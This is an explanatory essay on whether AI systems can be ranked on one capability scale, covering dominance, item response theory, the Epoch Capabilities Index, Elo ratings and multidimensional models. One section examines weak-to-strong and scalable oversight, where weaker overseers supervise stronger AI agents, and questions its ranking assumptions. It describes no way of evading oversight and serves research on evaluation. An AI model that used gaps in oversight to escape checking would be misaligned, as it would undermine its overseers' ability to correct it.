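# Whether AI systems can be ranked by capability, and why oversight arguments depend on it

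## What it means to call one AI system more capable than another

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, defines an AI system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how well it can perform them. Companies announce their strongest model yet, officials worry that another country's models are catching up, and safety researchers propose that weaker systems could supervise stronger ones. These comparisons place AI systems on a single scale, much like ranking people by height. Height is a single quantity, so for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. Capability covers many different tasks, and it may or may not be possible to rank AI systems in the same way.

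One example is the gap between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through an interface its developer controls. Closed models have usually been ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) put the gap at about three months. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found when a public closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier.

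In cybersecurity the gap looked about twice as wide. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October 2026. That placed it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

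The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they rest on different indices and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, after the cybersecurity comparison and before Raschka's. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Closer comparisons show the same pattern, though. On the general version of its index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The best-matched case is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found different lags for the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on two kinds of cybersecurity test. On 70 short tasks, each aimed at a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack by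 itself, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

Mathematicians have exact terms for when things form a line. Write x ≥ y for "x is at least as capable as y". Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, a paper on how to compare the algorithms that train neural networks, set out the standard conditions. The relation ≥ is a partial order if

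- x ≥ x for every x;
- whenever x ≥ y and y ≥ z, also x ≥ z;
- x ≥ y and y ≥ x never both hold for two different things.

Together these conditions rule out circles, in which x outranks y, y outranks z and z outranks x. A total order meets one further condition: for any x and y, either x ≥ y or y ≥ x. A total order therefore has a verdict on every pair, while a partial order may leave some pairs without one. (Two models with identical scores strictly break the rule about different things. The usual remedy is to let them share a place.)

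Numbers form a total order, so giving each model a single score always produces a ranking. Ranking is harder when each model has several scores. This table uses invented scores out of 100.

| | Writing code | Finding security flaws | Reviewing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 75 | 55 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| Human expert | 50 | 78 | 95 |

Each row is a capability profile, which lists a system's ability level for each kind of task or skill. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task considered and better on at least one. Model A dominates Model B because it writes better code, finds more flaws and ties on contracts. Model A and Model C are incomparable, meaning each is better than the other at something. Of the six pairs in the table, dominance ranks only one, A over B.

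Counting tasks won can't turn the other five comparisons into a ranking, because the results run in a circle. Model A beats Model C on two tasks out of three, Model C beats the expert on two out of three, and the expert beats Model A on two out of three.

Averaging does give a total order, because it turns each row into a single number. The expert comes first with 74.3, then Model A with 73.3, Model C with 65 and Model B with 63.3. Without contracts, the expert drops from first place to last. Any average that gives every task some weight will keep Model A above Model B, but the order of every other pair depends on the weights. Twelve total orders of these four are consistent with A's dominance over B, and the scores give no reason to prefer one of them. Researchers mostly choose a single number anyway. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of partially ordered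 sets, notes that a single criterion discards information whenever the algorithms trade off differently across measures.

Dominance also depends on the list of tasks. Model C dominates the human expert on code and security flaws alone, but not when contracts are added. Adding tasks can end one system's dominance over another, but it can't create dominance between two systems if each is already better at some task on the list.

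*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, shows how a ranking can depend on which skills are compared. Its example coder has skill 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and its writer has the reverse, so the two are incomparable. Its coordinator has skill 1 at both, so on those two skills the coder dominates the coordinator, being better at coding and equal at writing. But the model also gives each worker a level of coordination, the capacity to help others work together, and the coder no longer dominates once this is included, because the coordinator has 0.97 and the coder 0.75. In a model economy of six coders and six writers, hiring two such coordinators raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, although the coordinators would rank last on any test of solo work. The paper reserves the word "supercompetent" for AI that exceeds every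 human at every task skill, which is a claim of dominance over the whole human population.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

Someone who calls model A more capable than model B may mean only that A beats B on a particular task, which is the easiest claim to test. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that on the hardest setting of the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the best AI model wins 20% of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. These win rates give very little evidence about who is better at anything other than Slay the Spire on that setting.

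A stronger claim is that A dominates B, meaning that A beats or ties B on every task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains taken from a standard theory of human abilities. GPT-5 scored higher in seven domains and tied in the other three (long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed), so it dominates GPT-4 across these ten. However, each domain score adds up narrower tests, and two models can swap places on a narrow test without changing the order of their totals.

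The most ambitious claim is that A has more of one underlying ability, something like general intelligence, which drives performance across tasks. This is a claim about causes, and dominance doesn't establish it. GPT-5 could dominate GPT-4 because OpenAI improved several unrelated skills at once. Having more of the underlying ability doesn't guarantee dominance either, since a model could still lose on a task that requires knowledge only its rival has. The model with more of the ability would be ahead everywhere, luck aside, only if success on every task depended on that ability alone and always rose with it.

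Capability profiles offer a hint about whether a single ability explains most of the differences between AI systems. If it does, the profiles should have much the same shape and differ mainly in height. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this pattern among several AI systems across eight dimensions. Language and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were among the strongest for most systems, and action planning was among the weakest. This is consistent with a single ability, but also with several abilities that similar training methods improve together. Even systems with broadly similar profiles can be incomparable, because a system that is stronger on most dimensions may be weaker on one.

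In practice, the distinction rarely matters for models of different generations. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It also notes that almost any benchmark will rank models released years apart in the same order, while benchmarks may well disagree about models released close together. Calling one model stronger than another is therefore safest when nobody would dispute the ranking.

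Comparisons with people are even harder, because AI systems' ability profiles differ considerably from human ones. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a system in ten mental faculties, such as reasoning, attention and learning, and calculating the share of a sample of adults it outperforms in each. A system above the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. But a system that outperformed nearly everyone at reasoning and fell below the median at learning would have no single rank among them.

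### Capability and score

A score records what a system did on one occasion, which may differ from what it is capable of doing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account under which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". On this account, a score can be too low because the system didn't "try". During AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). A refusal looks like a failure in the results, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past it. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly understate their capabilities.

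Scores can also be too high. Burnell and colleagues warn that public benchmark questions may have appeared in models' training data. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks is consistent with that warning.

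Scores are also noisy. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. In Epoch AI's index data, Claude Opus 4.7 has 156.18 points and GPT-5.4 has 156.13, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, so the 0.05-point gap doesn't justify any conclusion about the models. Noise can also make two score profiles cross when the underlying abilities don't, or keep them from crossing when the abilities do.

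Testers can also choose between testing a bare model and testing the whole system that developers deploy, which adds instructions, software tools and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They accept the awkward result that a model seems more intelligent with better software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Systems may therefore rank in a different order from the bare models inside them.

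### Overseers, agents and weak-to-strong oversight

An overseer is a person or system that checks or trains another system, called the agent. A programmer who reviews an AI's code before running it is an overseer, and so is a small model that flags suspicious actions by a larger one. In weak-to-strong oversight, a less capable overseer supervises a more capable agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also study nested oversight, which repeats this arrangement in steps. Weak-to-strong oversight is needed because developers shape the behaviour of AI models partly by having people rate it, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether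 that code follows their intentions or is safe to run. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as reliable supervision of systems whose capabilities may exceed those of a human or otherwise weak evaluator.

Calling an overseer "weak" and an agent "strong" assumes that the two can be ranked. This is easy in Burns and colleagues' experiments, because the models belong to one family and differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. Engels and colleagues give every model one rating for general capability and assume that the agent's is higher than the overseer's, arguing that otherwise a trusted overseer stronger than the agent would already exist. That inference requires a total order, in which an overseer that isn't weaker than the agent must be at least as strong. In a partial order, the two may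 not be comparable. Suppose the human expert in the table oversees Model A. The expert is much worse than the model at writing code, somewhat better at finding flaws in it and far better at reviewing contracts. The expert is neither weaker nor stronger overall, and whether the oversight works will depend on which of those skills the checking requires.

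## One number per model: item response theory and capability indices

A benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, and models soon improve past that range. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a very bad one both score 0% on a hard test, while a good model and a very good one both score 100% on an easy test. Comparing models released several years apart therefore means comparing scores from different tests. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and educational testers address it with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together from the answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies IRT to AI models.

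### From a score to a place on the scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They give each AI model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together these predict the model's score on the benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, C − D is 0 and the expected score is σ(0), or 50%. The curve flattens out near 0% when capability is far below difficulty, and near 100% when it is far above. Ordinary IRT works with single questions, but Ho and colleagues use one average score per benchmark because many benchmarks have no published question-by-question results.

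The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
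| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. Weaker models score lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, while stronger models score higher on it. So although the formula puts models in one fixed order, which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model.

Running the formula backwards turns a score p into a distance from the benchmark:

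C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Lewis (2026) gives an example with α = 1 in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such scales. One model scores 88% on a benchmark, which puts it about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2. Another scores 27%, which puts it about 1 unit below, since ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1. The models are therefore about 3 units apart. This gap doesn't depend on the benchmark's difficulty, which cancels out, but it does depend on the slope, α. With α = 0.5, the same scores would put the models about 6 units apart.

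### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose every slope is 1, to keep the arithmetic easy. On an old benchmark, model P scores 27% and model Q scores 88%. On a newer benchmark, Q scores 27% and model R scores 50%. P and R have no test in common, but each can be compared with Q. If the old benchmark has difficulty 0, then P is at −1 and Q is at 2. Q's 27% on the new benchmark puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. R's 50% means that R is also at 3, so R is 4 units more capable than P. The formula also predicts that P would score about 2% on the new benchmark and R about 95% on the old one.

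The comparison of P with R is valid only if Q has the same capability on both tests. If Q is unusually good at what the old benchmark covers, the calculation overestimates Q's capability, which leads it to overestimate the new benchmark's difficulty and then R's capability.

Real data contain many such links, so a single odd model distorts the results less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every number. Neither version uses release dates or computing power. Epoch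 AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when none of its own results have changed, because everything is fitted together.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit, so both must be chosen arbitrarily, as they were for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding the same amount to every C and every D changes no prediction, since only the differences between them matter. Dividing every C and D by some number k while multiplying every slope by k also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

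A negative k would reverse the ranking and fit the data equally well. The index rules this out by allowing only positive slopes.

### The ranking comes from the formula

Because the slopes are positive, if model X has a higher C than model Y, then X has a higher expected score on every benchmark. C − D is higher for X on each benchmark, and multiplying by a positive α and applying the increasing function σ both preserve that order. X therefore dominates Y in expected scores. Because every model gets one number, the method yields a total order whatever the scores look like.

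In the previous section's invented table, Model A scored 90 to Model C's 60 at writing code, while C scored 85 to A's 70 at finding security flaws. No choice of capabilities, difficulties and positive slopes can produce both results as expected scores. The fit has to put one of the two models ahead on both tasks and treat the result where that model scored lower as error.

A clean ranking on the index is therefore no evidence that AI systems can be ranked on a single scale of capability. The evidence has to come from the gaps between predicted and actual results, which should look like noise if one number per model is enough. Cases where a lower-ranked model beats a higher-ranked one count against a single scale if they are too large or too regular to be noise.

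Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities and say they chose one for simplicity. Their predictions still do fairly well, accounting for 86% of the variation in scores. But their data run from 2023 to late 2025, and models improved so much in that time that a single number would account for much of the variation even if models of the same age were often incomparable. The average squared error implies a typical miss of about ten percentage points, which on WeirdML is also the expected difference between a model at 145 and one at 150. Misses of that size can easily reverse the order of two models that are close together on the index.

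Some of the misses follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for image tasks. They are right to be cautious, because many of the scores come from outside testers who gave different models different software tools. Still, random noise wouldn't favour one company's models on one kind of test and another company's on a different kind. They also cite an analysis of essentially the same data that found a second dimension, on which Claude models stand out.

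Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some fields. To calculate them, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit and recalculates only the models' capabilities (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model can then score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI also says that a highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further by estimating several abilities for each model.

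The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though no model's answers would change. This makes little difference when comparing models of different generations, but when two models are each better at something, it can determine which one ranks higher, as the weights did for the averages in the previous section.

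### Elo ratings and hidden circles

Chess players use a scale with almost the same mathematics. In the Elo system, a player with rating S₁ beats a player with rating S₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((S₂ − S₁) / 400))

The Elo formula is the IRT formula with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty, and with the same slope for everyone, about 0.0058. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. (Draws usually count as half a win.) The 3-unit gap between the models that scored 88% and 27% would be about 520 Elo points.

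Elo ratings are a rescaled logarithm of the strengths in an older formula, the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, each player has a positive strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning, or a 67% chance. AI researchers use such ratings when they have contest results instead of test scores. On the LMArena leaderboard, for example, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

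These ratings place players on a single line even when their results don't fit one. In the invented table, Model A, Model C and the human expert form a cycle: on tasks won, each beats one of the others and loses to the third. If we treat each task as a game and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the results, all three get the same strength because each won half its games. The ratings therefore don't show the cycle, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, although one side won each pairing by two tasks to one.

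Adding Model B makes the problem worse. If ties count as half a win, Model A now has 5.5 wins from nine games, the expert 5, Model C 4 and Model B 3.5. When everyone plays everyone else equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings put players in the same order as their number of wins, so Model A comes first and the expert second. The formula gives Model A slightly better than even odds against the expert, who beat it on two tasks out of three. Model A ranks first because of its results against Model B, which have no bearing on how it does against the expert.

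Lewis mentions the same weakness in a footnote, saying that Elo works badly for games that resemble rock, paper, scissors. The ratings alone don't show whether a leaderboard has this problem, but its users could check by comparing the predicted results for each pair of models with the real ones.

### Order without distance

Even if AI systems can be ranked in a line, the distances between them may not mean anything. Distances are meaningful on an interval scale, where one unit is the same amount everywhere. For example, a rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and converting to Fahrenheit doesn't change that. Lewis argues that the ECI gives a rough order of models but is not an interval scale, because its distances come from the curve Epoch AI assumed.

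If a company's models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark in three successive years, the logistic curve with α = 1 puts their capabilities at 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the second gain is slightly larger than the first. If a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% replaces the S-curve, the models keep the same order, but the first gain is 40 points and the second is 9, so progress has slowed to less than a quarter of its earlier rate.

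Ho and colleagues fitted both curves to their data. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line 86.8%, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer either. The distortion is smaller in practice than in the example, because the index combines many benchmarks and a model near the ceiling of one will be in the middle range of another. Lewis accepts that swapping curves would mostly change the details.

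The more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models more and more sharply, scores could rise as steadily as they would under constant progress. IRT can distinguish the two cases only by assuming a shared shape, and Lewis doubts that real benchmarks have one.

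Mokken scaling, an older method from the study of tests, drops that assumption. It requires only that expected scores on each benchmark never fall as capability rises, so the curves can otherwise have any shape. Researchers can then stretch one part of the capability scale and squeeze another, adjust the curves to match, and get exactly the same predictions. The scale therefore gives only the order of the models, not the distances between them. But Mokken scaling still puts every model on a single line, so it can't represent incomparable systems, and reversals like those on SWE-Bench Verified and GeoBench count against it as much as against the ECI.

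The Rasch model makes a stronger assumption, that every question has the same slope, so one unit of ability always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. Test designers who find questions that fit the model get a real interval scale, but it measures success at answering those questions. In Lewis's example, one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four. The first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. This problem nearly disappears for chess, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it.

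Epoch AI calls its index linear and says that in theory a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The one informal check available counts against this claim. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people found the first step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the early scores are unreliable. Lewis gives a simpler explanation, which is that nothing in the method ties its units to impressiveness.

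The same disagreement affects a more important claim, that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Before April 2024, the best models in Ho and colleagues' data improved by 0.35 units a year, and afterwards by 0.69. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared in the same period, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The acceleration might therefore come partly from a change in what the index measures. Lewis rightly calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could have looked the same.

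Claims that one model is ahead of another still hold despite all this, provided that one line fits the models reasonably well and the gap is larger than the uncertainty. Relabelling the scale also doesn't change predictions of a model's score on a given benchmark, or lags measured in time. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, depends only on when a closed model first reached the same score, and stretching the scale doesn't change that date.

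A model that scores 160 is ten points above GPT-5, which is twenty points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but we can't conclude that the first lead is half as large as the second except in the index's own units. Percentage comparisons are even less meaningful because they also depend on the scale's zero, which would be arbitrary even on a perfect interval scale. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the current scale, but was 35% to 46% higher on the original one, depending on the version of Sonnet.

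### Anthropic's use of an index for Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic used a capability index in a safety assessment in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. The company wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up AI development. If so, each new model might improve on the last by more, and the index would rise more steeply.

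Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added its own unpublished results. The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests connect the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with those of the public index. To measure how much progress had sped up, Anthropic took its models that had each set a new high, fitted one straight line to the earlier models' scores and another to the later models' scores, and divided the second slope by the first. It tried three different models as the break between the lines, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so by this measure progress had become roughly two to four times as fast.

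The card lists several reasons for caution. The lines are based on a small number of models. Most of the benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, so its score is very uncertain. Anthropic is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could give the model's strengths more or less weight. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. It also couldn't tell whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

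Apart from these limits in the data, the assumed curve matters because the ratio depends on distances being comparable between the lower and upper parts of the scale. In the example of scores rising from 50% to 90% to 99%, the second gain divided by the first is 1.09 with one curve and 0.23 with the other. Anthropic's choice of zero and unit size doesn't affect the ratio, since both cancel out. The range from 1.86 to 4.3 reflects only the choice of breakpoint, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the curve.

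Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but, using evidence beyond the ratio, concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace. Through interviews with the people involved, it traced the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI, though it says it can't publish the details. Any AI speed-up in building Mythos Preview would also have had to come from earlier models. Staff who used Mythos Preview reported getting about four times as much done, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because research also needs computing power. When the company looked into several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, it found that the contributions were smaller than reported.

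The evidence from later models about the trend is mixed. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that its best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year before Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above that trend line. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was on the steeper trend that began with Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that model's release. Anthropic still includes the index in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, and judges that the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research is in line with current trends.

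## Several abilities per model: multidimensional item response theory

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't describe two models that are each better than the other at something, because it gives each model one number. Multidimensional item response theory (multidimensional IRT) gives each test-taker several abilities and lets each question depend on them to different degrees. Educational testers developed it for exams that measure more than one thing. *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Ackerman, Gierl and Walker, 2003) explains it with a ninth-grade mathematics test from Alberta, Canada. Two reviewers with years of teaching experience judged that all 35 questions required general mathematical ability and that six also required spatial ability. If they were right, a pupil who is good at algebra but bad at picturing shapes will do worse on those six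 questions than a single maths score predicts.

### Skills that add up and skills that are all needed

In the most common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a·θ − d)

Here θ is the test-taker's list of abilities, a is the question's list of loadings (how much it depends on each ability), d reflects how hard the question is, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The product a·θ multiplies each ability by its loading and adds up the results, so with two abilities it is a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. With one ability, the formula becomes the one behind the index. Because α(C − D) = αC − αD, the loading is the slope α, and d is the slope times the difficulty, αD. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives both formulas for AI benchmarks, with models as the test-takers.

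Testers call this model compensatory because more of one ability can make up for less of another. The third question on the Alberta test had a loading of 0.55 on mathematical ability and 0.30 on spatial ability. A pupil who is one unit behind in mathematics therefore needs about 1.8 units more spatial ability (0.55 / 0.30) to have the same chance of answering it correctly.

The non-compensatory model requires every skill at once. It works out a separate probability for each skill and multiplies them:

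P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

The numbers b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties for the two skills. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the smaller factor, however strong the model is in the other skill.

Suppose model A has abilities (2, 0) and model B has (0.5, 1), and a task has loadings of 1 on both skills and no added difficulty. Under the compensatory formula, A's total is 2 and B's is 1.5, so A has an 88% chance of success and B has 82%. Under the non-compensatory formula, B is ahead, by 46% to 44%. Improving A's first skill further would raise its chance of success close to 100% under the compensatory formula, but never above 50% under the non-compensatory one. The non-compensatory formula is probably closer to how long jobs work when one failed step ruins the result. Ackerman and colleagues focus on the compensatory formula because testers have studied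 and used it far more.

### When one model is ahead on every task

Under the compensatory formula, A and B change places when the loadings change. The percentages in this table assume d = 1.

| Task's loadings | Model A (2, 0) | Model B (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | total 2, score 73% | total 1, score 50% |
| (0.5, 1) | total 1, score 50% | total 1.25, score 56% |

A's abilities minus B's are (1.5, −1), so subtracting B's total from A's gives A a lead of 1.5a₁ − a₂ on a task. A is ahead when the second loading is less than 1.5 times the first, and B is ahead when it is more. The difficulty d cancels out, so making a task harder changes both scores but not their order.

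The same subtraction works for any two models and any number of abilities. A is ahead on every task exactly when

a·(θ_A − θ_B) > 0 for every loading vector a in the task set,

where a loading vector is a task's list of loadings, pictured as an arrow. Each new task adds a condition and removes none, which is why a longer task list can end a dominance but never create one.

A can dominate B even though B has more of the second ability. If every task has loadings (1, 0.5) or (1, 1), A leads by 1 on the first kind and by 0.5 on the second. A would also lead on any task whose loadings are a weighted average of these, because its lead there would be the same weighted average of 1 and 0.5. B prevents A from dominating only if some task depends heavily enough on the second ability. When no loading is negative, having more of every ability is sufficient for dominance but not necessary.

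A total order is certain, whatever the models' abilities, only if all the loading vectors point the same way. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) do, since the second is twice the first. A task with loadings (2, 1) separates models more sharply but weighs their abilities in the same proportion, so the single number θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ gives the order on both tasks. If two loading vectors point in different directions, the two tasks would rank some possible pairs of models in opposite orders, though those pairs may not exist in practice. A model with abilities (3, 2) beats both A and B on any task with positive loadings, and if every new generation improved in every ability, every such task would rank the generations in the same order.

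The condition on loading vectors doesn't apply to the non-compensatory formula, because there difficulty also affects which model does better. With both loadings at 1, A has a 44% chance of success and B has 17% on a task with difficulties (2, −2), but A has 12% and B has 25% on a task with difficulties (−2, 2). A model with more of every ability still does better on every task.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses distances instead of loadings. It gives each model an overall ability and each question an easiness, and places them all as points on a plane. The quantity inside σ is ability plus easiness minus the distance between model and question, so a model does better on questions closer to it. Model A dominates model B if A's overall ability exceeds B's by more than the distance between them. A is then ahead on every possible question,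 because no question can be closer to B than to A by more than that distance. If A's lead is smaller than that, B is ahead on questions located at B's point.

### The axes are a choice

Researchers can estimate the total a·θ from test results, but not a and θ separately. They can therefore describe the same models with different abilities if they adjust the loadings to match. For example, they could replace A and B's two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₁ + θ₂, which turns the axes by 45 degrees and stretches them.

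| | Old axes | New axes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's abilities | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Model B's abilities | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| First task's loadings | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Second task's loadings | (0.5, 1) | (−0.25, 0.75) |

Every total is the same as before. A's total on the second task, for instance, is −0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 1. But A is now ahead on both axes, whereas B was ahead on the second of the old ones. B still does better on the second task because that task has a negative loading on the first new ability, so having more of that ability makes a model worse at it.

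Shang, Tang and He (2026) note in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* that the data determine the numbers in multidimensional item response models only up to a linear transformation, which includes any rotation or stretching of the axes. Whether one AI system is ahead of another on axis 2 therefore depends on how researchers chose the axes, but whether it is ahead on every task depends only on the totals, which no change of axes can affect.

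Researchers can narrow the choice of axes by banning negative loadings, which rules out the new axes in the table but usually leaves others. They can also decide in advance that some loadings are zero, as Ackerman and colleagues did for spatial ability on 29 of the 35 Alberta questions. Naming the axes is a separate matter of interpretation. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) fits between one and ten dimensions to AI models' results on the safety benchmark HarmBench, and points out that extra dimensions may improve predictions without showing what they measure.

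Even the number of abilities can be hard to establish. In 6,000 pupils' answers to the Alberta test, one statistical test found the six spatial questions clearly distinct from the rest (p = 0.004). A second method found only weak signs of more than one ability, and a third never put the six questions in a group of their own. The statistical model with two abilities reproduced the correlations between questions hardly any better than the model with one. AI researchers usually have far fewer test-takers, a few dozen or a few hundred AI models.

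### When a right answer lowers an ability score

Suppose we estimate a pupil's mathematical ability at 0.5 from their answers to purely mathematical questions. From their answers to a second set of questions, which draw equally on mathematical and spatial ability, we estimate that the two abilities sum to 2. Our estimate of their spatial ability is then 1.5. Now suppose the pupil had answered one more question in the first set correctly, and that this raised our estimate of their mathematical ability to 1. The estimated sum would still be 2, so the extra correct maths answer would lower our estimate of their spatial ability to 1.

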